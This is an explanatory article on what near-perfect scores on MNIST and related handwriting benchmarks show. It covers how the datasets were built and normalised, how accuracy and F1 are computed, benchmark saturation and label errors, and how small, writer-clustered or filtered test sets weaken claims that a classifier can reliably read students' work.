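# What near-perfect scores on MNIST-derived handwriting benchmarks show about a classifier's real-world reliability

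## MNIST, the datasets built from it, and what a score of 0.99 measures

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images, each of a single handwritten digit. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made it in 1994 from handwriting samples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it has been a standard exercise in machine learning ever since. Researchers train a program on 60,000 of the images, and its score is the fraction of the remaining 10,000 that it labels correctly. A competent program scores about 0.99. Other researchers have reprocessed the same digits, added letters to them or joined them into longer numbers, and programs score just as high on some of the resulting test sets.

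A few authors go further and treat such a score as a sign that a program can read handwriting outside the test, including students' answers to mathematics questions. *MNIST-Fraction* (Ahadian, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes images of fractions built from MNIST digits, reports scores of 0.99 as "outstanding consistency and reliability", and names automated grading as one use. Whether a score can support that conclusion depends on what it counts and whose handwriting is in the test.

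### From an image to a label

A digit classifier receives an MNIST image as a grid of numbers, 28 wide and 28 high. Each of these 784 numbers represents one pixel and lies between 0 for background and 255 for full ink. The classifier uses a formula with many adjustable coefficients, called parameters, to turn them into ten scores, one for each digit. Usually a last step called softmax converts the scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, so that developers can treat them as probabilities. A rule then picks the label. According to *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020), the most common rule is to take the class with the highest probability.

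An image might score 0.90 for 4, 0.08 for 9 and almost nothing for the other digits, and the output would be 4. The output would also be 4 if the scores were 0.41 for 4 and 0.40 for 9. The basic rule always outputs one of the ten digits, even for a coffee stain or a letter q, because some score is always the largest.

During training, the program works through labelled images and adjusts its parameters to make fewer mistakes on them. A formula with enough parameters can more or less memorise those images, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence that it will read new ones correctly. Developers therefore hold back a test set. Many also set aside a validation set for choices that training does not settle, such as how large the network should be or when to stop. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) stress in *EMNIST* that the validation set has to be separate from the test set. If a developer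 tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck with those particular images.

Holding back data for testing is an old practice. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace what may be its first use to Woody Bledsoe. He received a set of 1,800 letters and digits, on punch cards, that two Bell Labs researchers had collected from 50 people. Bledsoe trained on the characters from 40 of them and tested on those from the other ten. Because he split the data by person, his test measured how well the method worked on the handwriting of new people, which a school would also want to know.

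### Two groups of writers

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines to process handwritten census forms and asked NIST for data to assess the available methods. According to Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, NIST spent several years collecting forms from thousands of the Bureau's field staff around the country and from 500 high school students in Maryland, who were included as a challenging test from a new population. Each form called for 130 digits, 13 of each kind. NIST intended developers to train their systems on the field staff's digits (the census set) and test them on the students' (the student set). In a 1992 comparison of systems, the students' digits were much harder to recognize.

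MNIST's makers, LeCun, Cortes and Burges, did not like this arrangement. Their page, *The MNIST Database*, argues that sensible conclusions from a learning experiment should not depend on which part of the data is used for training and which for testing. To mix the two groups, they sorted the student set by writer, then put the first 250 students' digits into a new training set and the other 250 students' digits into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each. They filled both sets up to 60,000 with digits from the census set, and scaled and centred every digit in its frame. No writer's digits appear in both sets. They released only 10,000 of the test images, about half from students and half from census workers.

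Much of the finer detail was lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images back to their sources in the NIST files. MNIST's makers call the census set SD-3 and the student set SD-1, but Yadav and Bottou say these names are wrong; the students' digits are in NIST's Special Database 7. The makers also say the census half of the test set comes first, but the students' half does. Anyone who relies on the makers' order to score the students separately will swap the two halves.

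The MNIST test set combines digits from two groups of writers. The first 5,001 images come from a pool of 250 students, and the other 4,999 come from only 48 census workers. Yadav and Bottou describe the census workers' digits as very clean by comparison and as contributing little to the total error. The usual score therefore averages results on a harder half and an easier half, written by fewer than 300 people in total. For example, if a classifier with an accuracy of 0.99 makes 80 of its 100 errors on the students' digits, its error rate is 1.6% on those digits and 0.4% on the census workers' digits.

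None of this made MNIST unfit for its purpose. As Hardt and Recht note, its makers intended it from the beginning as a benchmark for comparing methods, and LeCun kept an informal league table of results for years. A comparison is fair as long as every method is tested on the same images, even if those images don't resemble everyday handwriting.

### The datasets that came after

Datasets with MNIST in their name, or in their ancestry, differ a good deal in what their makers did to the images.

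Yadav and Bottou made QMNIST by reprocessing NIST's original scans. They worked out by trial and comparison how MNIST's makers had cropped and shrunk the scans, then produced near-exact copies of the MNIST images and rebuilt the 50,000 test digits that the makers had never released. Each image comes with a record of who wrote it, and the full collection has 402,953 digits by 3,579 people. From these records, Wagstaff counts 539 writers in MNIST's training set. The figure on the makers' page is about 250, which fits the number of students alone.

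EMNIST adds letters to MNIST's digits. It draws on MNIST's parent collection, Special Database 19, which NIST describes as its entire corpus of handprinted training material, with some 810,000 character images from 3,600 writers. Cohen and colleagues converted all of it to MNIST's image size and file format. The largest version has 62 classes (ten digits, 26 capitals, 26 small letters), and a 47-class version merges the capital and small forms of letters that look alike, such as C and c. Because the full collection has far more digits than letters, and more common letters than rare ones, they also made smaller versions with equal numbers in each class. Like MNIST's makers, they pooled characters written by students and census workers, but they then split them into training and test sets at random, which does not by itself keep each writer's characters in the same set.

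Other datasets combine several digits into one item, which changes the layout but adds no new handwriting. Wagstaff used QMNIST's records to build 10,000 US postcodes, 10,000 cheque amounts and 10,000 times of day, each from one person's digits. MNIST-Fraction stacks digits above and below a bar, which is itself an MNIST 1 turned on its side.

Other datasets copy only MNIST's file format, so that existing programs can load them without changes. Wagstaff lists notMNIST (the letters A to J), Fashion-MNIST (articles of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese hiragana). *BHDD* (2026) adds a set of Burmese digits, collected from its own writers, with no writer in both the training and test sets. None of these datasets contains NIST digits, so they are not MNIST-derived in the sense used here, and a high score on Fashion-MNIST is no evidence about how well a classifier reads handwritten digits.

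For the datasets that do reuse the digits, the number of datasets is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. A classifier that does well on MNIST, QMNIST and the digits in EMNIST has been tested three times on the same population, Census Bureau staff and Maryland teenagers of about 1990. Wagstaff notes the same limit in the postcode and cheque datasets, and warns that the sample may not be diverse enough to represent the broader population.

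### Accuracy, F1 and their averages

The scores in this literature are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table with a row and a column for each class that records how many images of each true digit received each label. Accuracy is the share of all images labeled correctly, and the error rate is the share labeled incorrectly.

Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Take the eights. Recall is the share of true eights that the classifier labels 8; precision is the share of images labelled 8 that really are eights. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

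F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average is. In an example from Grandini and colleagues, a model with precision and recall both at 80% has an F1 of 80%, while one with 60% and 100% has the same ordinary average but an F1 of 75%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to work with: twice the number of correctly labelled eights, divided by the sum of the number of images the model labelled 8 and the number of true eights.

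Macro F1 and weighted F1 both average the class F1 scores into one figure. Macro F1 is the plain average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its number of images. Some authors, including Grandini and colleagues, use the name macro F1 for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz notes that the two versions of macro F1 can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases. Opitz also reviewed 42 overview papers from a series of language-processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

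Average F1 can add nothing to accuracy when the classes are the same size. If a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images, 1,000 of each digit, its accuracy is 0.99. If it misses ten images of each digit and wrongly assigns each label ten times, every class has an F1 of 2 × 990 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.99, so the average is also 0.99. MNIST's test set is close to this balance, with 980 zeros and 1,135 ones according to *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017).

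Real errors are less evenly spread across the digits. The network in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024), which had an accuracy of 98.46% on MNIST, made its fewest errors on zeros and its most on eights. In an extreme version of the example, all 100 errors are eights that the classifier labels 3. The F1 for eights drops to 2 × 900 / (900 + 1,000) = 0.947, and the F1 for threes drops to 2 × 1,000 / (1,100 + 1,000) = 0.952. The other eight digits each have an F1 of 1, so the macro F1 is 0.98997. It has changed by less than 0.0001, even though the classifier now gets one eight in ten wrong.

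The reason is partly arithmetic. It follows from Opitz's formulas that when all classes are the same size, accuracy equals average recall and weighted F1 equals macro F1. Macro F1 can then differ from accuracy only if the classifier predicts some digits more or less often than they occur, and with 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, those frequencies can't differ much. A paper that reports accuracy, macro F1 and weighted F1 of 0.99 on balanced classes is therefore giving roughly the same information three times.

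The test set might also include a rare eleventh class: 50 images of the slash that some people write in fractions. If the classifier makes ten errors on each digit, as in the even case, but labels every slash as a 1, it gets 9,900 of 10,050 images right. The F1 averages are no longer equal, because the F1 for slashes is 0 and the 50 false positives lower the F1 for ones to 0.966.

| Test images and errors | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
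|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal classes, ten errors on each | 0.9900 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| Ten equal classes, 100 eights labelled 3 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| Ten equal classes and 50 slashes, all slashes labelled 1 | 0.9851 | 0.8978 | 0.9827 |

The classifier in the last row never recognises a slash, yet its accuracy still rounds to 0.99. Macro F1 does add information here. The same could happen on the Burmese digits of *BHDD*, whose test set ranges from 6,856 zeros to 389 nines. A classifier that got every nine wrong could still reach an accuracy of 0.986, but its macro F1 could not exceed 0.90.

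Even so, the middle row of the table shows the risk of relying on any average. The trouble with the eights shows up in their recall, 0.90, which is reported separately. Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes, for the further reason that recall does not depend on how common each class is in the test. It therefore carries over to a setting with a different mix of digits, provided the digits themselves look the same. Precision does depend on the mix, and so does F1, because it is calculated partly from precision.

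### The inference under examination

All of these figures come from the confusion matrix, and the matrix comes from the test images. To get from there to a classroom takes further assumptions, which authors seldom write down. They are independent of one another. A score can be a very precise estimate for a benchmark that looks like no student's work, and a classifier can label every digit on a worksheet correctly and still get the answers wrong, say by losing track of which digits belong together. If one of the assumptions fails, the classifier may of course still turn out to work well on student handwriting, but the score is then no longer the reason to believe it. Written out, the argument runs:

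1. The score is a sound estimate of how the classifier performs on the benchmark, meaning on fresh images that come from the same source in the same way.
2. The benchmark resembles the students' writing, in who the writers are, how they write, and how their writing gets from paper to image.
3. The score counts the errors that matter in use.

Conclusion: the classifier will be reliable on student work.

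## Why almost every method scores near 0.99 on these digits

A score of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a classifier's reliability when it is easy to reach, as it is on MNIST. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe reaching 99% as "rather easy" and place the difficulty in the remaining hundred test images. The score is easy to reach largely because people had removed most of what makes handwriting hard to read before any classifier received the digits.

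### What MNIST's makers did to each digit

Deng points out in *The MNIST database of handwritten digit images for machine learning research* that the standard databases in this field contain digits already cut out and normalised (adjusted to a common size and position). Preparing MNIST's digits this way took four steps, most of which LeCun and colleagues describe on their page.

1. NIST cut each digit out of its form and stored it as a separate black-and-white image, 128 pixels wide and 128 high. A classifier therefore never has to find a digit on a page, ignore a printed line or a crossing-out, or decide where one digit stops and the next begins.
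2. MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and kept its proportions, so a 1 stays narrow. Large and small handwriting come out the same size. (So would the small raised 2 in x² and an ordinary 2.)
3. The scaling program gave pixels on the edge of a stroke a shade of grey, depending on how much ink fell inside them. Two strokes in nearly the same place then produce nearly the same numbers. With pure black and white, a tiny shift could flip a pixel from 0 to 255.
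4. The makers worked out each digit's centre of mass, which is the average position of its ink, and moved that point to the middle of a 28 by 28 frame. This removes differences in position.

After normalisation, the digits differ mainly in shape, slant and stroke thickness. Some researchers remove the slant too, and the effect on the scores gives an idea of how much normalisation helps. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list from 1998, straightening the same people's handwriting cut the error rate of a nearest-neighbour method from 5.0% to 2.4%, and that of a small neural network from 4.7% to 1.6%.

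Classifiers also depend on exactly how the digits were tidied. Yadav and Bottou discovered a rounding error in the centring step that leaves a digit's centre of mass, on average, half a pixel from the true centre of the frame. The shift is too small to notice by eye, but a classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test images, which still have the error. This is probably because the shift changes the grey edge of every stroke in the same direction, so the classifier is tested on a different pattern of edges from the one it learned.

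Cohen and colleagues didn't follow MNIST's preprocessing exactly either when they made EMNIST. They blurred each NIST image, centred the digit by its outer edges instead of its centre of mass, and let it fill the frame up to a border of about two pixels. Anyone who feeds new handwriting to a classifier trained on MNIST has to make similar choices, and part of the score depends on matching those MNIST's makers made in 1994.

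### How far simple methods get

Once every digit has the same size and position, comparing images pixel by pixel starts to work. The most extreme demonstration is David Robinson's *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (posted as dgrtwo, 2017), a short program that takes two digits, say 0 and 1, and rates each pixel by how well its darkness alone tells them apart. Fashion-MNIST's creators then cited his work as evidence that MNIST was too easy.

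*Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) reports how well a single pixel can separate each of the 45 pairs of digits. The best pixel for each pair was chosen on the training images and tried on the test images, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. One pixel separates 0 from 1 with an accuracy of 0.99, because the middle of a 0 is empty and the middle of a 1 is not. Fifteen pairs reach at least 0.9, and the worst pair, 3 and 5, reaches 0.76. But the method works even better on Fashion-MNIST, where 33 pairs reach 0.9, although its full ten-way task is harder for classifiers. The one-pixel result therefore illustrates how regular the images are but is a poor measure of how easy the whole benchmark is.

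A more informative test uses all 784 pixels but combines them in the simplest way. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks one digit if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. If some set of weights gets every image right, the two digits are linearly separable. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, ran a solver that either finds such weights or establishes that none exist. Over all 70,000 images, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are separable. In the seven exceptions, the solver could not separate 3 from 2, 5 or 8, nor 8 from 2 or 5, nor 9 from 4 or 7.

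Hajnal's solver had the labels of both the training and test images, so a linear rule fitted only to the training images may still get some test images wrong. It is also much harder to separate one digit from the other nine together, and Hajnal found no digit for which that is possible. Accordingly, a plain linear classifier has an error rate of 12.0% in LeCun and colleagues' list. Methods that can draw curved boundaries do far better in Yadav and Bottou's measurements, which used the ordinary training images without straightening them or adding distorted copies.

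| Method | Error rate | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 295 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 161 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 147 |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 0.82% | 82 |
| ResNet-18, a larger one | 0.41% | 41 |

The nearest-neighbour method in the first row stores the 60,000 training images, finds the three that differ least from a new image, pixel by pixel, and takes a vote among their labels. It reaches an accuracy of 0.97 without learning anything about digits. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can detect a curve or a corner wherever it occurs. LeNet-5, a convolutional network designed in the 1990s, already scores above 0.99.

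The large training set also helps. It has about 6,000 examples of each digit, so a new image usually resembles one of them closely. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2006) cites a rule of thumb in character recognition that ten times as much training data roughly halves the error rate.

Sorting separate, neatly framed digits into ten classes seems to be easy for current methods in other scripts as well as on NIST's digits. *BHDD*, which introduced a dataset of Burmese digits, reports scores above 99% for all three models it tested. The best model made 47 errors on 27,561 test images, and about half of those errors involved 0 and 1, which in Burmese are a closed circle and an open one.

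### Error rates from 1998 to 2025

The lowest error rate that LeCun and colleagues list from 1998 is 0.7%, or 70 errors, by several convolutional networks working together. By 2003, a single convolutional network trained partly on artificially distorted digits had reached 0.4%. Keysers calculated in 2006 that a majority vote among four existing systems would give 0.35%. In 2012, a committee of 35 networks reached 0.23%.

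Later improvements amounted to a few images at a time. Baldominos, Saez and Isasi (2019), in *A Survey of Handwritten Character Recognition with MNIST and EMNIST*, collected more than 70 results with an error rate under 1%, the best at 0.21%. Convolutional networks dominate the list, but it also includes support vector machines and refined nearest-neighbour methods with error rates a little over 0.5%. Tabik, Alvear-Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *MNIST-NET10*, cite further records of 0.19%, 0.17% and 0.13%, and reached 0.10% by combining two large groups of classifiers.

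Later in 2020, An and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.09%, or nine errors. They chose the winning combination by its score on the test images; random combinations averaged about 19 errors. Even so, Hajnal still gives 0.09% as the best published result, as does *Bayesian perspectives for quantum states and application to ab initio quantum chemistry* (2025), which uses MNIST as a side test for a method from physics.

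Ben Noureddine (2025), in *Handwritten digit recognition*, reports a higher accuracy, 99.97%, but describes splitting the data 80–20 instead of using the standard 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Because the test images differ, this result is not directly comparable with those on the standard test set.

From 1998 to 2020, the record fell from 70 errors to nine. That is a large relative improvement, but it amounts to only 61 images out of 10,000, so it is very weak evidence about how much better the newer systems would do in a classroom.

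### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous images rather than flaws in the classifiers. Keysers shows test images that could be a 3 or a 5, or a 4 or a 9, and argues that nobody could tell which from the image alone. One image is labeled 9, but he suggests that people might prefer a classifier that outputs 4. If so, even the best possible classifier would score below 100% on MNIST.

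Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such cases systematically in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They trained a network, used its predictions to pick the 100 test images whose labels looked most doubtful, and showed each one to five paid online workers. The workers could choose the official label, the network's alternative, both or neither. At least three of the five backed the official label for 85 images. A majority preferred the network's alternative for ten images and said neither digit was right for three. The remaining two had no majority.

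That is 0.15% of the test set. The table shows how much of a classifier's total error these images would account for if it disagreed with the official label on all of them.

| Error rate | Wrong out of 10,000 | Share due to the 10 images with a preferred alternative | Share due to all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 100 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% | more than 100% |

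These are upper limits for the 15 known cases, because a real classifier will agree with some of the doubtful labels. But Northcutt and colleagues checked only the 100 images that their method picked out, so the other 9,900 may contain more bad labels. The five online workers could also be wrong about a label.

The bottom row implies that a classifier with nine errors must agree with the official label on at least six of the 15 disputed images, and on at least one of the ten where most people saw a different digit. Beyond this point, a classifier improves its score partly by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Among 34 models tested on the images with correctable labels, the one that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones.

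Cohen and colleagues say the labels become questionable at an accuracy of 99.7%, which fits the table reasonably well. Tabik and colleagues say no human could correctly classify the digits behind their last ten or so errors. But the known doubtful images account for at most 15 of the 100 errors made by a classifier that scores 0.99. At least 85 are on digits whose labels nobody has shown to be wrong.

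### What saturation means

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when many methods score close together, just below the highest possible score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied 60 benchmarks for language models, gives a more exact definition. A benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling, which the study estimates from the best score so far. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below what is possible, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may outperform them.

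To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s₁ and s₅, by its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it:

standard error = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

saturation index = exp[ −(gap / standard error)² ]

Here m is the square root of the number of test items, so that very large test sets don't dominate the comparison. An index near 1 means the scores are too close to separate.

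Akhtar and colleagues did not include MNIST among their benchmarks, but their index can be calculated for its last five record error rates, which run from 0.19% down to 0.09%, a gap of 0.10 percentage points. With m = 100, the standard error is 0.53 points and the index is 0.96, in their highest band. With m = 10,000, the full test set, the standard error is 0.053 points and the index drops to 0.03, in their second-lowest band. The gap is slightly less than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, even with the larger m, so chance could still account for it. The index, however, is evidently sensitive to the choice of m. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for their own benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band, although the ranking of the benchmarks was much more stable.

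Saturation is easy to confuse with overfitting, a fault in which a model adapts to the peculiarities of particular images and does worse on new ones from the same source. Repeated use of one test set can have a similar effect on a whole field's scores. Neither is necessary for saturation, which can happen simply because a benchmark is easy. The nearest-neighbour method has almost nothing to tune, yet it gets 97% of MNIST's test digits right.

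Saturation does not by itself mean that a task is solved. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes MNIST as solved because the best error rates are far below 1%, which is fair if the task is to label normalised digits from the same population of writers. According to Akhtar and colleagues, scores at the ceiling show mastery of an ability only when the benchmark is a valid measure of that ability. Otherwise, the models may differ in ways that the test cannot detect. A school wants to know whether a classifier can read its students' work, and a higher MNIST score cannot show that MNIST measures that ability.

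### What a saturated score is still good for

A score near 0.99 shows that the program loads the images properly and matches them with the right labels. It also shows that the training procedure works and that the model can learn ten digits from examples and recognise new instances of them. Cohen and colleagues say this kind of check has become MNIST's main use.

A low score is more informative than a high one. If the labels don't match the images, accuracy will be around 0.10. A convolutional network that scores 0.95 is doing worse than a method that only compares pixels, so its developer should look for a mistake in the code or settings before attributing the score to the handwriting. Ben Noureddine's results may include an example of such a mistake. A convolutional network scored 99.90% on MNIST and logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 92.5%, but a combination of the two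 scored only 88.67%. There may be an innocent explanation, but the code should be checked when a combination does worse than both of its parts.

MNIST experiments are also quick to run. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* recommends the dataset for comparing algorithms on a small scale, because the images are clean, small and numerous, and more than 50 passes through the training set usually take a few minutes on one ordinary graphics card. With enough repetition, even small differences become visible. An and colleagues trained 30 networks with batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and 30 without it. The average accuracy was 99.76% with it and 99.63% without, a difference well outside the margin of error. Yadav and Bottou found that methods ranked in almost exactly the same order on MNIST's test images as on 50,000 further digits from the same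 source. MNIST is therefore useful for deciding whether an idea is worth testing in a more demanding experiment.

But authors often don't say that this is all they want from MNIST. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) finds that papers often don't explain in detail why MNIST is a suitable test for their model. It allows that this omission may matter less when the claims are only about MNIST, and more when the authors have a general use in mind. *Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2025), for example, reports an accuracy of 99.30% on MNIST, which is 70 errors, the same number as the best system of 1998. It calls this accuracy competitive with the state of the art and credits its method with "improved robustness and generalization", though it also says that the method needs testing on more diverse data.

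## What small, hand-picked or reused test sets can show

An accuracy of 0.99 on a test set estimates how often the classifier would be right on further images from the same source. If MNIST's makers had released a different 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits they prepared, every published score would be slightly different. How far off the estimate is likely to be depends on how many images the test contains, how many people's handwriting they include, who picked them, and how often developers have already tried their methods on them.

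### The range around an error rate

Suppose a classifier gets k of n test images wrong, so that its measured error rate is p = k/n. The textbook 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

The 95% means that if someone repeated the test many times with new random images, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. For 100 errors in 10,000 images, the formula gives an error rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. A score of 0.99 on the full MNIST test set is therefore fairly precise.

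Five errors in 500 images also give a score of 0.99, but the Wald interval is unreliable for a test this small. The pattern-recognition blog post *error in error* (37steps) gives a rule of thumb that the test should be large enough to produce at least ten errors on average, which takes 1,000 images if the true error rate is 1%. The formula also uses the measured error rate to calculate the interval's width, so a lucky sample with very few errors produces an interval for the error rate that is both too low and too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated tests of 20 items with a true success rate of 95%, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 66% of the time.

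The Wilson interval avoids most of this trouble. It goes through the possible true error rates and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed number of errors. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| Errors | Accuracy | Wald interval for the error rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.80% to 1.20% | 0.82% to 1.21% |
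| 5 in 500 | 0.99 | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0.43% to 2.32% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.45% |

With 10,000 test images, the Wald and Wilson formulas give nearly the same confidence interval for the error rate. With 500, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so the true error rate could be more than double the measured 1%. With 100, the Wald interval includes negative error rates, which are impossible.

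If a classifier makes no errors, the Wald interval for its error rate shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the classifier were certain to be perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this as one reason to prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one on small tests. The rule of three gives a quick estimate. A classifier with true error rate e gets n images in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once e exceeds roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 100 images therefore rules out only error rates above about 3%, while a perfect score on 300 rules out those above about 1%, and on 500 those above about 0.6%.

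The same limits apply to each digit separately. A balanced test of 500 images has only 50 eights, and a classifier that labels all 50 correctly could still mislabel up to 6% of eights in the long run.

An F1 score needs a different method because it combines two proportions. Anglin recommends the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates F1 each time. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. The plain bootstrap tends to give overly optimistic intervals for high scores on small tests, so Anglin first adds four made-up cases: a correct positive, a false positive, a correct negative and a false negative.

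In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) recommend testing character recognizers with error rates of around 1% on at least 10,000 independent characters, the size of MNIST's test set. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then at most 1.25 times the measured one. They add that 100 writers could supply the characters by writing 100 each, but this is enough only if characters by the same writer are independent.

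### Digits by the same writer

A classifier's errors on digits written by the same person are usually not independent. Someone who leaves the top of a 9 open will probably do so every time, and a classifier that mistakes one of those nines for a 4 will probably mistake the others too. Ten nines by that person therefore provide less information about the classifier than ten nines by ten people.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is the share of the variation in the classifier's results, right or wrong, that comes from differences between writers. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who wrote a digit. If ρ is 1, the classifier reads everything by some writers correctly and everything by the others incorrectly. Anglin takes the correction from a 1965 textbook on survey sampling, where the same problem arises when interviewers question several people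 in one neighbourhood. With m digits per writer,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would carry as much information as the test set. It replaces n in the Wilson formula.

The 4,999 census digits in MNIST's test set come from 48 people, about 104 digits each. Suppose that ρ = 0.02, though the real value depends on the classifier and would have to be estimated from its errors on each writer. With an average error rate of 1%, even a ρ this small gives writers' error rates a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, with most writers near zero and a few at 3% or more. The design effect is then 1 + 103 × 0.02 = 3.06, so the 4,999 digits estimate the error rate about as precisely as 1,630 independent digits would.

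The students' half has almost the same number of images, but they come from a pool of 250 people, or about 20 digits per person. The table shows the effective sample size of each half for several values of ρ.

| Assumed ρ | 4,999 digits by 48 census workers | 5,001 digits by 250 students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,999 | 5,001 |
| 0.01 | 2,460 | 4,200 |
| 0.02 | 1,630 | 3,620 |
| 0.05 | 810 | 2,560 |
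| 0.10 | 440 | 1,720 |
| 1 | 48 | 250 |

In the last row, each writer counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same two extremes for language models, where a test may ask several questions about one passage of text.

The effect on the usual MNIST score is modest. For a classifier with 100 errors, 80 of them on the students' digits, a ρ of 0.02 widens the interval from 1% ± 0.2 to about 1% ± 0.26. The increase is small because the poorly sampled half has few of the errors. The set that Guyon and colleagues suggest, with 100 characters from each of 100 writers, would be equivalent to about 3,400 independent characters at the same ρ.

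The correction matters more for a small test with few writers. Suppose the 500 images with five errors came from ten students who wrote 50 digits each. At ρ = 0.02, they carry about as much information as 250 independent images. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few writers, because ten people give only a rough estimate of how much writers differ. This lowers the figure to about 190. The Wilson interval for the error rate then runs from 0.3% to 3.7%, though the reported accuracy would still be 0.99.

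Confidence intervals can be much too narrow if they ignore which person wrote each sample. When Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.11, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Collecting samples from more people helps more than collecting more from the same people. For 400 texts, a true score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin found an interval of ± 0.043 with ten texts per person and ± 0.093 with 50. Altered copies of a single image are even more alike than digits by one writer, so adding them to a test set raises n but adds almost no information.

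### Leaving out the hard images

Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for the removal of images that would have been difficult for the classifier. People often have good reasons to remove such images. A digit may be smudged, cut off or so badly written that the person labelling it gives up. Software can also drop images unintentionally, as NIST's program for cutting digits out of the forms did with some of the hard ones.

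If d is the share of images dropped, the error rate on the complete set is

total error = (1 − d) × e_kept + d × e_dropped

where e_kept and e_dropped are the error rates on the images kept and the images dropped. Suppose that a dataset's makers drop 5% of the samples, and that a classifier gets 1% of the remaining ones wrong but would have got 30% of the dropped ones wrong. The total error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.99, and the classifier's accuracy on everything people wrote is below 0.976.

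| Share dropped | Total error if 10% of the dropped images are misread | If 30% are | If all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.29% | 1.99% |
| 5% | 1.45% | 2.45% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 1.90% | 3.90% | 10.90% |

Dropping one image in a hundred would hardly matter at an accuracy of 0.80, but at 0.99 the true error rate can be double the measured one, because the dropped images may hold as many errors as all the others together. A larger test set does not correct this. With 10,000 images left after dropping, the interval is still 0.8% to 1.2%, which does not include 2.45%.

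Researchers sometimes describe which samples they excluded, so readers can at least see the problem. *Recognition of handwritten Roman Numerals using Tesseract open source OCR engine* (2010) tested Tesseract, a program for reading printed text, on handwritten digits. It reports accuracies of 92.1% and 86.59% on two test sets, excluding samples that the program could not cut into separate digits. The paper excludes them because these failures have nothing to do with how well Tesseract recognises a digit once it is separated. That is fair for measuring recognition alone, or for a school where a teacher reads whatever the program rejects, as long as the school knows how much that will be. But if a program rejected a tenth of the digits and nobody read them, 92.1% accuracy on the rest would mean that it had read only about 83% of all the digits correctly.

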